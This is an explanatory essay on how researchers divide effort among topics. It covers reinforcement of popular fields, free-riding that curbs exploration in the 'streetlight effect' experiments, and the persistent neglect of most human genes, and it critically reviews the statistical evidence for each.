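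The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement can change which option a group favours, but weaker evidence of how strong reinforcement is in science. A listener risks a few minutes on a popular song and loses nothing if thousands of others download it too, whereas a researcher may spend years on a problem and gain little by being the hundredth person to work on it. The effect of seeing others' choices also depends on what a group already knows about its options. Separate laboratory work on herding examines this.

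### How strongly do scientists follow large topics?

*Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly Than Physicists?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2016) measured something close to g. The researchers used the subject codes that databases assign to papers to divide each discipline into thousands of narrow topics. For each year (or each month, in biomedicine), they compared the number of new papers on a topic with the number already published on it. They modelled the number of new papers as proportional to topic size raised to an exponent, and estimated the exponent that fitted best. An exponent of 0 would mean that large and small topics attract the same number of new papers, and an exponent of 1 would mean that the number of new papers is proportional to a topic's size.

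The exponents were positive in all four disciplines and lower in top journals than elsewhere. As an illustration, the last two columns of the table below show the long-run results of the two-field model with a 10% bias and the exponents for ordinary journals.

| Discipline | Exponent, top journals | Exponent, other journals | Long-run ratio from a 10% bias | Effort wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 0.33 | 0.45 | 1.19 | 0.4% |
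| Economics | 0.52 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 0.9% |
| Physics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.42 | 1.5% |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.92 | 3.29 | 15% |

If these exponents are a fair guide to g, a slight bias causes a large misallocation only in mathematics. In biomedicine, researchers would have to prefer the easier field by nearly 70%, rather than 10%, to waste a tenth of their effort. Mathematics is a surprising exception, since mathematicians have a reputation for following their own interests, and Li and colleagues had no explanation for it.

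Some groups of mathematics papers had exponents above 1, the range in which one field can take nearly everything. These included papers by researchers in China and papers with many authors, for which the exponent reached 1.2. Chinese researchers also followed large topics more closely than Americans, Germans or Japanese in physics and economics. Li and colleagues suspect that cash bonuses for publishing and the concentration of funding in large teams partly explain this. If so, policy can change how strong reinforcement is within a discipline.

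There are three reasons not to read the exponents as direct estimates of g. First, the measured exponent overstates reinforcement when topics tend to be large because they are appealing. If size influenced no one but some topics were permanently more interesting than others, the interesting topics would become large and keep attracting papers in proportion to their size, so the method would give an exponent of 1. Second, many new papers come from people who already work on a topic, not from newcomers choosing between topics. Third, the exponents change with how finely a database divides its subjects.

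Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the largest topics may be large because they have the most scientific value, in which case following them would be sensible. No objective measure of value exists to test this. The lower exponents in top journals hint that researchers doing the best work are less drawn to large topics. But the team found no clear relationship between the exponent and how often papers were cited, except in mathematics, where highly cited papers tended to follow large topics more.

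Large fields may also become slower to take up new ideas. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that published more papers each year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well known, the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely ever to join it. They suggest that scientists with too many new papers to read fall back on the ones everyone knows, and that a new idea is less likely to gain a following when many others appear at the same time.

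This reinforcement affects which papers get attention within a field, and it doesn't show that large fields attract too many researchers. It does suggest that overcrowding may do more harm than the logarithmic benchmark implies. If the hundred-thousandth paper of the year is less useful than the thousandth and also makes it harder for readers to notice a better one, extra researchers in a crowded field might add almost nothing.

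*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) provides more direct evidence of a barrier to newcomers. It compares the narrow research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with similar areas whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's former collaborators published less in the area, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more, by just over 8% on average. Many of these scientists came from outside the area and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

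A premature death has little to do with whether an area is running out of good questions, so the comparison avoids the problem that weakens the evidence on large topics. It suggests that established groups had been keeping out worthwhile work, perhaps because outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader whose allies controlled journals and grants. In the two-field model, a field's past success draws newcomers in, but here the star's presence kept them away and protected a particular approach to the subject. Azoulay and his co-authors show that a field's past can limit which ideas it pursues, but they show much less about how researchers divide themselves between fields.

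### Crowding and fading interest

Other forces make large fields less attractive. A newcomer to a crowded field has to share credit with more people and is more likely to see someone else publish her result first. If researchers' rewards matched the value they add under logarithmic returns, a field twice as large would be half as attractive, so g would be −1. The 10% bias would then lead to a ratio of only 1.05, about half the imbalance it would cause if researchers ignored field size. In a real field, colleagues and tools attract researchers while crowding deters them, and g represents the balance of the two effects. It could be well below 1 even where both are strong.

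Some evidence also suggests that accumulated status explains less waste than sociologists of science have supposed. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. The economists reasoned that someone who would give up a lot of salary for research funding must expect to use it productively. They inferred from the answers how productive each professor expected to be, and how far the actual division of money and time was from the one that would produce the most research.

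They estimated that a better division could raise total output by as much as 160%. They regard this as an upper bound because the answers were hypothetical and depended on professors' opinions of themselves. They then looked for the Matthew effect, the tendency of already successful scientists to receive more than their productivity warrants, and found a small one. Researchers whose grants, publications or citations were one standard deviation above average had roughly 5–10% more resources than was optimal in the model. Observable characteristics of this kind explained very little of the misallocation.

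This is only indirect evidence about research priorities, since the study is about how resources are divided among people, not problems. It also cannot detect reinforcement, because Bertolotti and colleagues cannot tell whether a professor is productive because of her own ability or because earlier grants gave her a better laboratory and more experienced staff. If past luck made her productive, the model will still treat giving her more money as efficient. The study is better evidence against the idea that committees give famous people a lot of undeserved money than against the idea that early advantages last.

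Birdwatchers call their version of this reinforcement the Patagonia picnic table effect. Someone finds a rare bird at a roadside rest stop near Patagonia, Arizona. Others come to see it, and with so many people looking, they find another rarity, which brings still more people. The rest stop becomes famous for rare birds, although it may be no better than dozens of similar places that nobody has searched. If the story is right, it is an almost perfect example of people concentrating their search where others have already looked.

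Laney, Hallman and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of rare birds on observer effort and subsequent rarity discovery*, tested it with records from eBird, a website where birdwatchers submit a checklist after each outing. They identified 273 occasions between 2008 and 2017 when a very rare bird appeared in the United States, and collected 119,623 checklists from the surrounding areas. For each occasion, they compared the period when the bird was present with periods before and after at the same place. Southern Arizona and Florida attract many rare birds anyway, so a comparison with the rest of the country would have made any famous site look special.

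Many more people came while the rare bird was there, but they did not find significantly more additional rarities, either per day (p = 0.597) or per checklist (p = 0.973). The rate was about 8 per 1,000 checklists whether or not a known rarity was present. More checklists at the same rate should have produced more discoveries per day, but additional rarities are so uncommon that the test may have missed a modest effect. Still, the results count against the popular belief that one rarity commonly leads to another.

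The decline in checklists after the bird left is more damaging to the story. Their number fell below its earlier level, which Laney and colleagues attribute to "location fatigue". Reinforcement needs something that outlasts the first burst of interest, and a departed bird leaves nothing that makes the next one easier to find. Research on a topic usually does leave something behind, such as trained students, shared data and instruments that only work on one kind of question. The amount a topic has accumulated may therefore be a better guide to whether researchers will stay with it than the number currently working on it.

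## Can accurate data make a group search worse?

A group can crowd onto one option even if its members have no bias towards it and don't care how many others have chosen it. They may do so just because they all know the option is fairly good. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, built a model of how this happens, tested it in a laboratory game, and looked for the same pattern in research on the genetics of disease. They attribute the crowding to free riding. Exploring something new is a burden on the person who does it, but everyone can use the result, so each person would rather leave the exploring to someone else.

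The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates economists' working papers before peer review, first issued the paper in May 2024. The June 2025 revision appears to be the latest version. Hoelzemann's University of Vienna page does not list the paper among his published or forthcoming articles.

### Why rational players stop exploring

The game has at least as many players as projects. Each project pays a low, medium or high amount. Players know how common each amount is, but not which project pays what. In each of two periods, they take turns choosing a project, seeing what earlier players chose. After everyone has chosen, all players learn what the chosen projects pay. In the second period, a player can keep the same project, move to a good one that someone else found, or try an untested one. Players keep what they earn in both periods, and sharing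 a project doesn't reduce anyone's payoff.

Suppose five players choose among five projects over two periods, and each project pays 0, 5 or 10 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An unknown project pays 3.5 on average. If nobody has any data, all the projects look the same, so a player gives up nothing by choosing one that the others haven't tried, and the group explores all five. The chance that at least one pays 10 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In the second period everyone takes the best project, which pays 8.2 on average, so each player expects about 11.7 over the two periods.

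Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project pays 5. A player who chooses it twice gets 10 for certain. If she tries an unknown project first, she gives up 1.5 on average in the first period (5 minus 3.5). She also has a 20% chance of finding a project that pays 10, which would earn her an extra 5 in the second period, for an average gain of 1. Exploring therefore lowers her expected total by 0.5, so she stays with the known project. The other players do the same. Each ends up with 10 instead of 11.7, and the group never finds a project that pays 10.

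Her calculation is correct, but it leaves out the other four players, who would each gain 1 on average from her search. Exploring would lower her own expected payoff by 0.5 but raise the group's total by 3.5. If four players explored the unknown projects while the fifth stayed with the known one, the explorers would expect about 11.5 each and the fifth player about 13. All five would do better than if nobody explored. But any of the four could do better still by joining the fifth, so they would need some way to hold each other to the plan.

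Comparing 67% with zero slightly exaggerates the harm, because the 67% includes the chance that the known project would have turned out to pay 10. If that project pays 5 but nobody knows it, the group has a 59% chance of finding a 10 among the other four, and each player's expected payoff is about 11.75. A group of five that knew about the 5 and still explored everything else would have the same average payoff. The data therefore do harm only by giving each player a reason to stop exploring.

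In general, if the three payoffs are L, M and H and their probabilities are p_L, p_M and p_H, a player stays with a known medium project when

M − (p_L L + p_M M + p_H H) > p_H (H − M)

The left side is what she gives up in the first period by exploring, and the right side is what she expects to gain in the second. For the data to make the group worse off, each player must also expect more than 2M when nobody has any data. Both conditions hold only when breakthroughs are neither too common nor too rare. Suppose in the example that the chance of a 5 stays at 30% while the chance of a 10 varies. If the chance of a 10 is above about 23%, an individual player does better by exploring. If it is below about 13%, the group is better off with the safe 5. With fifty projects and fifty players, the lower limit falls to about 2%, because a larger group is more likely to find a rare success and more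 people benefit from it. Such data could therefore make large research communities worse off even when breakthroughs are rare.

The players in this game are not impatient, mistaken or fond of easy work, and a project does not become more attractive as more people choose it. The model therefore has neither the shared bias nor the feedback from popularity that produced lopsided fields in the two-field model.

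### Looking for diamonds

Real people might explore anyway, out of curiosity, generosity or a taste for risk. To test this, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran the game online in December 2024 with 180 students recruited from the University of Vienna's experimental economics laboratory. In the main version, 120 of them played 480 rounds in groups of five. Five mountains each hid a topaz (60% probability), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In one set of payoffs, the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11. Before some rounds, the experimenters revealed the gem behind one mountain.

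| Gem revealed | Unknown mountains explored | Rounds with a diamond in which the group found it | Group earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| Topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| Ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| Diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs, the economists estimated that revealing a ruby lowered group earnings by about 5% and the chance of finding a diamond by 56 percentage points. The timing of the loss also fits the theory. Groups that saw a ruby earned about €5 more than groups without data in the first period, but about €8 less in the second, when they had fewer discoveries to use.

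The theory predicts that nobody will explore after seeing a ruby, yet players tried almost half of the unknown mountains. Exploring lowered a lone player's average earnings by only 0.2 to 1.0, depending on the payoffs. Attitudes to risk mattered too. The most risk-averse quarter of players were 13 percentage points less likely than the others to pass up the ruby in the first period, while the least risk-averse quarter were 17 points more likely. Because one explorer can inform a whole group, a few adventurous people can prevent much of the damage.

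The groups lost more than half of their discoveries but only 5% of their earnings. Lost earnings are the better measure of misallocation, and they were small partly because a diamond was worth less than two rubies. The loss could be much larger in a field where a breakthrough is worth a hundred times as much as a middling result, but researchers would then have more reason to look for one. If 30% of unknown projects give a middling result and most of the rest give nothing, a rational player ignores the chance of such a breakthrough only if fewer than about one project in 280 leads to one.

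In an earlier draft with the same title, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2022) reported a similar pattern in an experiment with 200 students in Toronto, who knew that the five mountains always hid one diamond, one ruby and three topazes. Revealing the ruby lowered individual earnings by 12% and the group's chance of finding the diamond by 48 percentage points. In the first NBER version, Hoelzemann and colleagues put the two losses at 17% and 54%. Across versions, the fall in discoveries has stayed close to half, while the estimated loss of earnings has ranged from 5% to 17%.

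### When latecomers earn less

The game assumes that the fifth person to choose a project earns as much as the first, but competition changes the result. If only the first three players to choose a project are paid, the other two have to look elsewhere, and in the worked example the group's chance of finding a 10 rises from zero to 36%. If only the first player is paid, everyone has to choose a different project and the chance is 59%, the same as if nobody had known about the 5.

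Hoelzemann and colleagues tested both rules in the laboratory, with about 30 people playing under each. When three players could profit from a mountain, revealing a ruby reduced exploration by 20 percentage points and the chance of finding a diamond by 24 points, though the effect on finding a diamond was significant only at the 10% level. Revealing the ruby had no clear effect on earnings. When only one player could profit, it made no difference to exploration or discovery. This mainly confirms that the players understood the rules, since anyone who shared a mountain would have earned nothing.

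Science lies somewhere between these rules. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that a project that comes second to a finding gets about 79% as many citations as a similar one that came first. Even that discount could be enough to restart exploration in the worked example. If players received only 79% of the value of a project that someone else had found, staying with the known project would yield 7.9 over two periods, while a lone explorer could expect about 9.0. But Hill and Stein also found that racing to be first can lower the quality of research.

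### Early leads in disease genetics

Geneticists face a choice much like the players'. More than 19,000 human genes carry instructions for making proteins. A scientist studying a disease can either follow up a gene that others have linked to it or try a new one. Finding a good target can lead to a drug, and other scientists can use the discovery too.

Hoelzemann and colleagues illustrate the danger with two rare conditions. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. The gene attracted attention, and scientists did not identify the true cause, mutations in ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the gene responsible, APC, in 1991, eight years before they found the cause of Tangier disease,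 although similar numbers of papers had been published on the two diseases.

To see whether this pattern is common, the economists used DisGeNET, a database of published links between genes and diseases, covering research from 1980 to 2019. They scored each gene as low, medium or high in value, and sorted diseases by the best gene linked to each before 2000. They then compared diseases whose best gene by then was of medium value with diseases linked only to low-value genes, adjusting for disease type and number of publications. They counted the discovery of a high-value gene as a breakthrough.

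The paper's introduction reports that, in a sample of 3,864 diseases, finding a medium-value gene early made a breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delayed it by 2.8 years on average. The main analysis gives smaller figures, 10.5 points and 1.7 years, from a regression on 4,760 of the 5,519 diseases in its sample. The larger figures match a check limited to diseases with more than 25 publications, so they may be left over from a draft that used that cutoff. Other reasonable analysis choices also change the result.

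| Version of the analysis | Change in the chance of a breakthrough | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample (at least 10 publications) | −10.5 points | 1.7 years |
| More than 25 publications | −16.2 points | 2.8 years |
| More than 5 publications | −4.3 points (not significant) | 0.9 years |
| "Early" means before 1995 | −2.4 points (not significant) | 0.6 years (not significant) |
| Only the top 5% of scores count as high | −2.3 points (not significant) | 0.6 years (not significant) |
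| Scores from the database's 2015 release | −4.9 points (significant only at 10%) | 0.9 years |

Among the diseases without an early high-value gene, only about a third had a high-value gene by 2019, so a fall of 10.5 points would be substantial. But in several of these versions the fall is too small to distinguish from chance, so the paper's description of the results as robust is too strong.

The delay adds little independent evidence. The paper's averages imply that the economists counted a disease with no breakthrough by 2019 as a wait of 39 years, so fewer breakthroughs automatically mean a longer average wait. Among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, the delay was 0.7 years and not statistically significant.

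The evidence that scientists explored less is more consistent. After an early medium-value lead, they studied about 0.14 fewer new genes per paper, or roughly 20% fewer, and the drop is significant in every version in the table. A year-by-year analysis shows a similar drop right after a medium-value gene was discovered and no sign of a decline beforehand. However, new genes per paper can also fall if scientists investigate as many new genes as before but write extra papers about the promising one.

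### What a medium score means

The DisGeNET score sums points from four kinds of evidence. Expert-curated databases contribute up to 0.6, experiments on mice or rats up to 0.2, and certain genetic databases up to 0.1. Each publication adds 0.01, up to 0.1. Hoelzemann and colleagues ranked the scores and called the bottom 60% low, the next 30% medium and the top 10% high. APOA1's link to Tangier disease is at the 60th percentile, on the line between low and medium.

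A medium score therefore means a moderate amount of evidence, not a moderate benefit to patients. The two are related, since gene–disease pairs with higher scores appear in more clinical papers, patents and approved drugs. But part of the score measures researchers' attention. A gene that nobody follows up can't accumulate much evidence, so the data will not show a breakthrough even if the gene is important.

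The scores also date from 2020, long after the scientists made their choices. A gene that looked middling in 1995 but later proved to cause a disease counts as an early breakthrough, so the medium group contains only leads that never proved to be causes. The economists found that scores from 2015 ranked gene–disease pairs in much the same order, but those scores don't measure what scientists believed in the 1990s either.

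Some diseases may have no high-value gene to find. Many common diseases result from small contributions by many genes, and research on them could produce one moderate lead after another without a breakthrough, however widely scientists searched. The economists therefore looked at diseases closely related to ones that had already had a breakthrough, where a good target was more likely to exist. Scientists working on these diseases still studied fewer new genes per paper after finding a medium-value one. This makes a lack of high-value genes a less likely explanation for the fall in exploration, but it doesn't show that the diseases without breakthroughs had such genes to find.

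### The mouse comparison

To separate the effect of an early lead from the nature of the disease, the economists needed a factor unrelated to the disease that led scientists to find medium-value genes early. They used the fact that many human genes have a close counterpart in mice, which makes them cheaper to study. These genes enter the scientific literature about 2.6 years earlier than comparable genes without a mouse counterpart.

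For each disease, they calculated what share of the candidate genes with mouse counterparts had medium value. The share was 7 of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome. Where the share was higher, scientists were more likely to have a medium-value gene as their best early lead. The share can therefore serve as an instrument, a variable that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through it. An economist can estimate how early leads affect later breakthroughs by using only the differences in leads that the instrument predicts.

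This method gives very large effects, a 60-point fall in the chance of a breakthrough and a delay of 16 years, partly because it compares diseases whose best early lead was medium with all other diseases, including the 58% that already had a high-value gene by 2000. Those diseases have a breakthrough by definition, so the medium group would look much worse even if a medium lead did no more harm than a low one.

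The instrument can also affect the outcome in other ways. A gene that counts as medium cannot also count as high, so a larger share of medium candidates limits the possible share of the high-value genes that define a breakthrough. The economists also based the share on candidates and scores from the whole period, so it partly reflects the later research they wanted to explain. And because mouse experiments add 0.2 to a gene's score, having a mouse counterpart can affect whether the gene counts as medium or high. The mouse data are good evidence that convenience influences which genes scientists study first, but they don't establish that an early medium-value lead prevents a breakthrough.

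The genetic evidence on competition is also weaker than the laboratory evidence. In the quarter of diseases with the fewest lead researchers, an early medium-value gene was associated with a 16.5-point fall in the chance of a breakthrough. In the quarter with the most, the fall was 4.4 points and not statistically significant, but that estimate is compatible with anything from a 35-point fall to a 26-point rise. The estimated delays were almost the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 years. Competition may weaken the effect in genetics, but these figures are also consistent with it making no difference.

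### From two periods to a career

A player in the two-period game has only one chance to profit from what she finds. If the worked example had a third period, she would have two chances to use a project that paid 10. Exploring would then gain her 2 on average, more than the 1.5 she would give up, so it would be worthwhile even if she cared only about her own payoff. Two of the five players would explore, and the group would find one of these projects in 36% of games instead of never. Free riding would still leave two projects untried, but the search would not stop. The two-period game therefore describes researchers on short contracts better than those who can spend decades using a discovery.

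The game also gives players more certain information than scientists have. Players know exactly what a medium project pays, whereas a geneticist's moderate lead might turn out to be the cause of the disease, so following it up may be a form of exploration too. She might also learn something useful about related diseases. Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this second possibility and found that a gene with medium value for one disease was only about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have high value for a related disease than a gene with no recorded link to any related disease. For a gene that already had high value for another disease, the difference was 23 points.

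The game also differs from real research in that everyone learns at once which projects yield nothing. This helps the group, even though the explorer gains little. Scientists often leave negative results unpublished, so others may repeat the same failed search. Exploration would then be worth less to the community than in the model, and the researcher who tried the unknown gene would still have spent the time and effort.

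## Why are most human genes still little studied?

Human genes are a good test of the streetlight effect because scientists know nearly all the options. They have had an almost complete list of protein-coding genes since an advanced draft of the genome was published in 2001. Databases record which genes each paper covers, so anyone can count the papers per gene. Experiments that test thousands of genes at once also provide partly independent evidence of which ones matter.

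Papers are spread very unevenly across human genes. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, report that 5% of genes account for half of publications. *Landscape of Gene Essentiality in Cancer Cell Death Pathways* counts 35,899 papers on the gene MTOR and two on H2AC16. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, measured the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every protein gets the same attention and close to 1 if one protein gets nearly all of it. The coefficient was 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022.

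*The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes* (Stoeger and Amaral, 2022) reports that 86% of human genes had appeared in the title or abstract of at least one paper by 2018, although fewer than half appear in any given year. An uneven distribution of research across genes could still be the right one, since some genes matter more than others.

### Old favourites

In 2011 Aled Edwards of the University of Toronto and five colleagues argued in Nature that mapping the genome had barely changed what scientists worked on. According to BioWorld's summary, they found that more than 75% of research on human proteins still dealt with the 10% that scientists had known about before the map. In a companion paper, *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, the same team (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011) counted papers on several protein families, including the 518 kinases,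 which regulate other proteins and include many drug targets. They ranked the kinases by their number of papers up to 2002, when a full list of the family appeared, and followed the top 50.

Those 50 kinases accounted for 84% of papers on the kinase family up to 2002, 77% from 2003 to 2008, and 74% in 2009. The bottom 300 accounted for 5% in 2009.

These figures can be roughly compared with the two-field model. Up to 2002, the average kinase in the top 50 had about 49 times as many papers as the average kinase outside it. For new papers over the next six years, the ratio was about 31. In the model, a reinforcement strength of about 0.9 would produce that change. This is twice the exponent that Li and colleagues measured for ordinary biomedical journals. Both estimates have the same weakness, and here the top 50 may have attracted more papers because they are more worth studying.

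Few papers studied the kinases BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2 in 2002, but many did in 2009. Between those years, geneticists had linked BRAF to cancer and the other two to Parkinson's disease. Stoeger and colleagues later found six genes whose popularity was rising sharply, in each case because scientists had recently recognised their medical importance. So strong evidence can draw researchers to an unfamiliar gene, but this doesn't happen often.

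### How one protein family got its favourites

The history of the nuclear receptors shows how a gene becomes popular with researchers. These 48 proteins switch genes on or off when a hormone or similar molecule attaches to them. Until the mid-1990s, most papers on them were about receptors whose hormones scientists already knew, such as those for oestrogen and progesterone. Researchers could add the hormone to cells and see what changed.

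In the mid-1990s scientists found about 30 more receptors, which they called orphans because nobody knew which molecules activated them. All looked like possible drug targets, and Isserlin and colleagues saw no reason at the outset to expect the order of popularity that later developed. The orphans that first attracted interest either had a genetic link to disease or caused interesting effects in mice when removed.

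Meanwhile, drug companies tried to make chemical probes, molecules that turn a particular receptor on or off, for the whole family. When a good probe came out, papers on its receptor increased relative to the rest. By 2009, each of the 19 most-studied receptors had a good probe that any laboratory could buy, but only two of the other 29 did. Receptors whose probes worked poorly or were not on sale remained little studied.

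By 1999, the six most studied receptors in the family were four hormone receptors and two of the newer receptors, PPARα and PPARγ. Those six receptors' share of the family's papers barely changed over the next decade, from 71% in 1999 to 72% in 2009.

Research on neglected proteins has trouble catching up because someone has to make the tools first. Edwards told The Scientist that a tool for an unstudied protein has no commercial value and is hard to justify to funders. He called the problem a "circular argument" because scientists usually justify a project by the importance of the protein, but may be unable to show that importance without the tool.

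Isserlin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate cause from correlation. Companies may have worked harder on probes for receptors that already looked promising, and all six leading receptors were targets of marketed drugs, which would attract papers anyway. The team also recommends making more probes, and one member, Timothy Willson, worked at GlaxoSmithKline and had helped develop such probes. Still, papers increased after the probes appeared, which fits the team's explanation. The explanation also fits ion channels, another protein family. Few of them have selective probes, and researchers' attention followed genetic links to disease instead. If the explanation is right, researchers favored the receptors for which chemists could make a good probe, whether or not those receptors mattered most for health.

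### Predicting which genes are popular

Stoeger and colleagues looked for similar effects across the genome. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features for each of 12,948 genes, trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes, and used it to predict the number of papers on each of the other 10%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would mean the model ordered the genes perfectly. A model with only 15 of the features did almost as well, at 0.61. Many of the 15, such as a gene's length and the amount of its RNA or protein in cells, affect how easily scientists could study the gene with older methods.

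An early start had lasting effects. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Adding the year of a gene's first report to the model raised the correlation to 0.75. Adding the number of papers on the gene's counterparts in other species instead raised it to 0.87. The model also predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features describing the genes' known links to disease raised that correlation only to 0.73.

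Importance could explain some of these results, since a gene that matters in people probably matters in mice too. Several of the 15 features also measure how well people or cells tolerate damage to the gene, which is a sign of importance rather than convenience. Comparing genes within a family partly avoids this problem because related genes are similar. The family member that scientists reported first, such as AKT1, tended to have more papers than the one they reported second, such as AKT2. But scientists may have found the first one sooner because it was more active or had more obvious effects.

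Old technical limits don't fully explain the neglect either. At the time of the study, 27% of the genes had less than one full paper's worth of coverage, counting a paper on several genes as a fraction for each. For 83% of these genes, databases already held information that could help someone plan an experiment.

### Where unfamiliar genes drop out

A laboratory can now test most of the genome in one experiment, so it no longer has to choose a gene before it starts. The experiment produces a list of "hits", genes that appear to be involved in whatever the laboratory is studying. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, followed the hits from 909 studies to find out at what stage the little-studied ones were lost.

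| Type of experiment | Studies | Genes that were hits | Hits named in the study's title or abstract | Hits named in titles or abstracts of citing papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic variants linked to a trait | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (40%) | 319 (31%) |
| Proteins that bind to each other | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (4%) | 407 (5%) |
| Changes in gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) | 692 (4%) |
| Effects of disabling each gene | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) | 19 (0.2%) |

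Little-studied genes were often hits, but the hits that scientists named in titles and abstracts came disproportionately from the best-studied fifth of all genes. Papers citing these studies either repeated the choice or only slightly corrected it. Little-studied genes were therefore lost mostly between the experiment and the finished paper, although Richardson and colleagues cannot tell at which step. The studies of genetic variants were a partial exception, because their median hit had already received more attention than 75% of genes.

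The small percentages in the table are not evidence of bias on their own, since an abstract has no room for thousands of genes. Being a hit can also mean very little, because the 148 studies of gene activity together produced 18,295 hits, nearly every protein-coding gene. Authors may have followed up the genes with the largest effects, though the pattern was the same under different thresholds for statistical significance. They may also have put familiar gene names in the abstract to help readers.

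*Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) suggests how the selection might work. Researchers usually run a list of hits through software that groups genes by function. The software relies on annotations, which are database entries about what each gene does. Curators compile them from published papers. A gene without annotations is left out of the analysis, while annotated genes get follow-up experiments, and the results add to their annotations. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* found one gene whose annotations linked it to more than 1,000 biological pathways, while 611 protein-coding genes had no annotations at all.

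The Gini coefficient for annotations in the main database rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, which Haynes and colleagues interpret as a sign that well-annotated genes were pulling further ahead. Part of the rise may instead reflect growth in the number of genes with annotations, from 9,664 to 17,314. Newly annotated genes start with few entries, so inequality can rise even while every gene gains annotations. A newer study by Phan and colleagues offers some support for this explanation. Among proteins that already had experimental annotations by 2013, inequality in knowledge of their molecular functions fell from 0.59 to 0.51 by 2022, while the figure for all proteins stayed near 0.6.

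Fear of being ignored doesn't seem to be a good reason to avoid little-studied genes. Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on less popular genes have tended to be cited more. Stoeger and Amaral found that since the mid-2000s, papers on newly highlighted genes have been about twice as likely as papers on old ones to rank among the most cited 5%. But these studies, like the chemistry study by Foster and colleagues, can cover only projects that led to a paper.

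### Do popular genes matter more?

Heavily studied genes matter more on average. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait or a low tolerance for damaging mutations. But the most-studied genes received 13 times as much attention.

The logarithmic benchmark gives a rough idea of how much research effort this gap might waste. Suppose two groups contain equal numbers of equally tractable genes, and one group is three to five times as important. Giving that group 13 times as much research would waste between 5% and 14% of the effort. If the popular genes are four times as important and three times as tractable, they should get 12 times as much research, and almost nothing is wasted. The size of the misallocation therefore depends on how tractable the neglected genes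 are, which none of these studies measured. The signs of importance are also crude, since a gene that slightly affects height counts about as much as one that causes cancer.

In the most recent study of the distribution, *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) compared the 500 most-studied genes with a random sample from the less-studied half. The proteins made by the popular genes had changed less during evolution, which suggests that changes to them tend to be harmful. The typical popular gene was also nearly four times as active. Importance is again hard to separate from convenience, because a gene that has changed little is also more likely to have a useful counterpart in mice, and an active gene is easier to detect. The sample left out genes with fewer than ten papers, so the most neglected genes may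 differ even more.

A gene can be important for the body without being important for a particular disease. Haynes and colleagues combined data on gene activity from more than 41,000 patients, covering 104 conditions, and checked whether the genes whose activity changed most in a disease had the most papers about that disease. The correlation was essentially zero (−0.003), and it was 0.017 when they used genetic variants instead of gene activity. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, likewise found no sign that the amount of research on a gene was related to any objective measure of its significance.

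The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence of misallocation than they seem. Haynes and colleagues included only gene–disease pairs with at least ten papers, which left out the most neglected genes. A gene can also cause a disease without its activity changing. BRCA1, for example, raises the risk of breast cancer through inherited mutations. And the number of papers was only weakly correlated with the number of annotations (0.110), so familiarity didn't explain much of the variation among these pairs either.

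Individual cases are more convincing. Of the genes that an NIH programme identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's drugs, 44% had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease, according to earlier work that Richardson and colleagues describe. The gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, but nobody followed it up until shortly before Stoeger and colleagues published their study, when experiments showed that it helps stabilise the junctions between cells.

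### Do familiar genes teach scientists more?

Another argument for concentrating research on well-studied genes is that knowing a lot about a gene makes the next study of it more informative. A scientist who knows which proteins a gene's product interacts with can ask more precise questions and better interpret a surprising result.

Phan and colleagues provide a rough test of whether familiarity makes research more informative. They scored what scientists knew about each protein's function in bits, giving more credit for specific or unusual functions than for common ones. A protein's share of attention in 2013 strongly predicted how much more attention it would receive by 2022, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But it hardly predicted how much scientists would learn about the protein, with correlations of 0.11 for molecular functions and 0.05 for biological processes. If familiarity made research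 much more informative, scientists should have learned more about the popular proteins.

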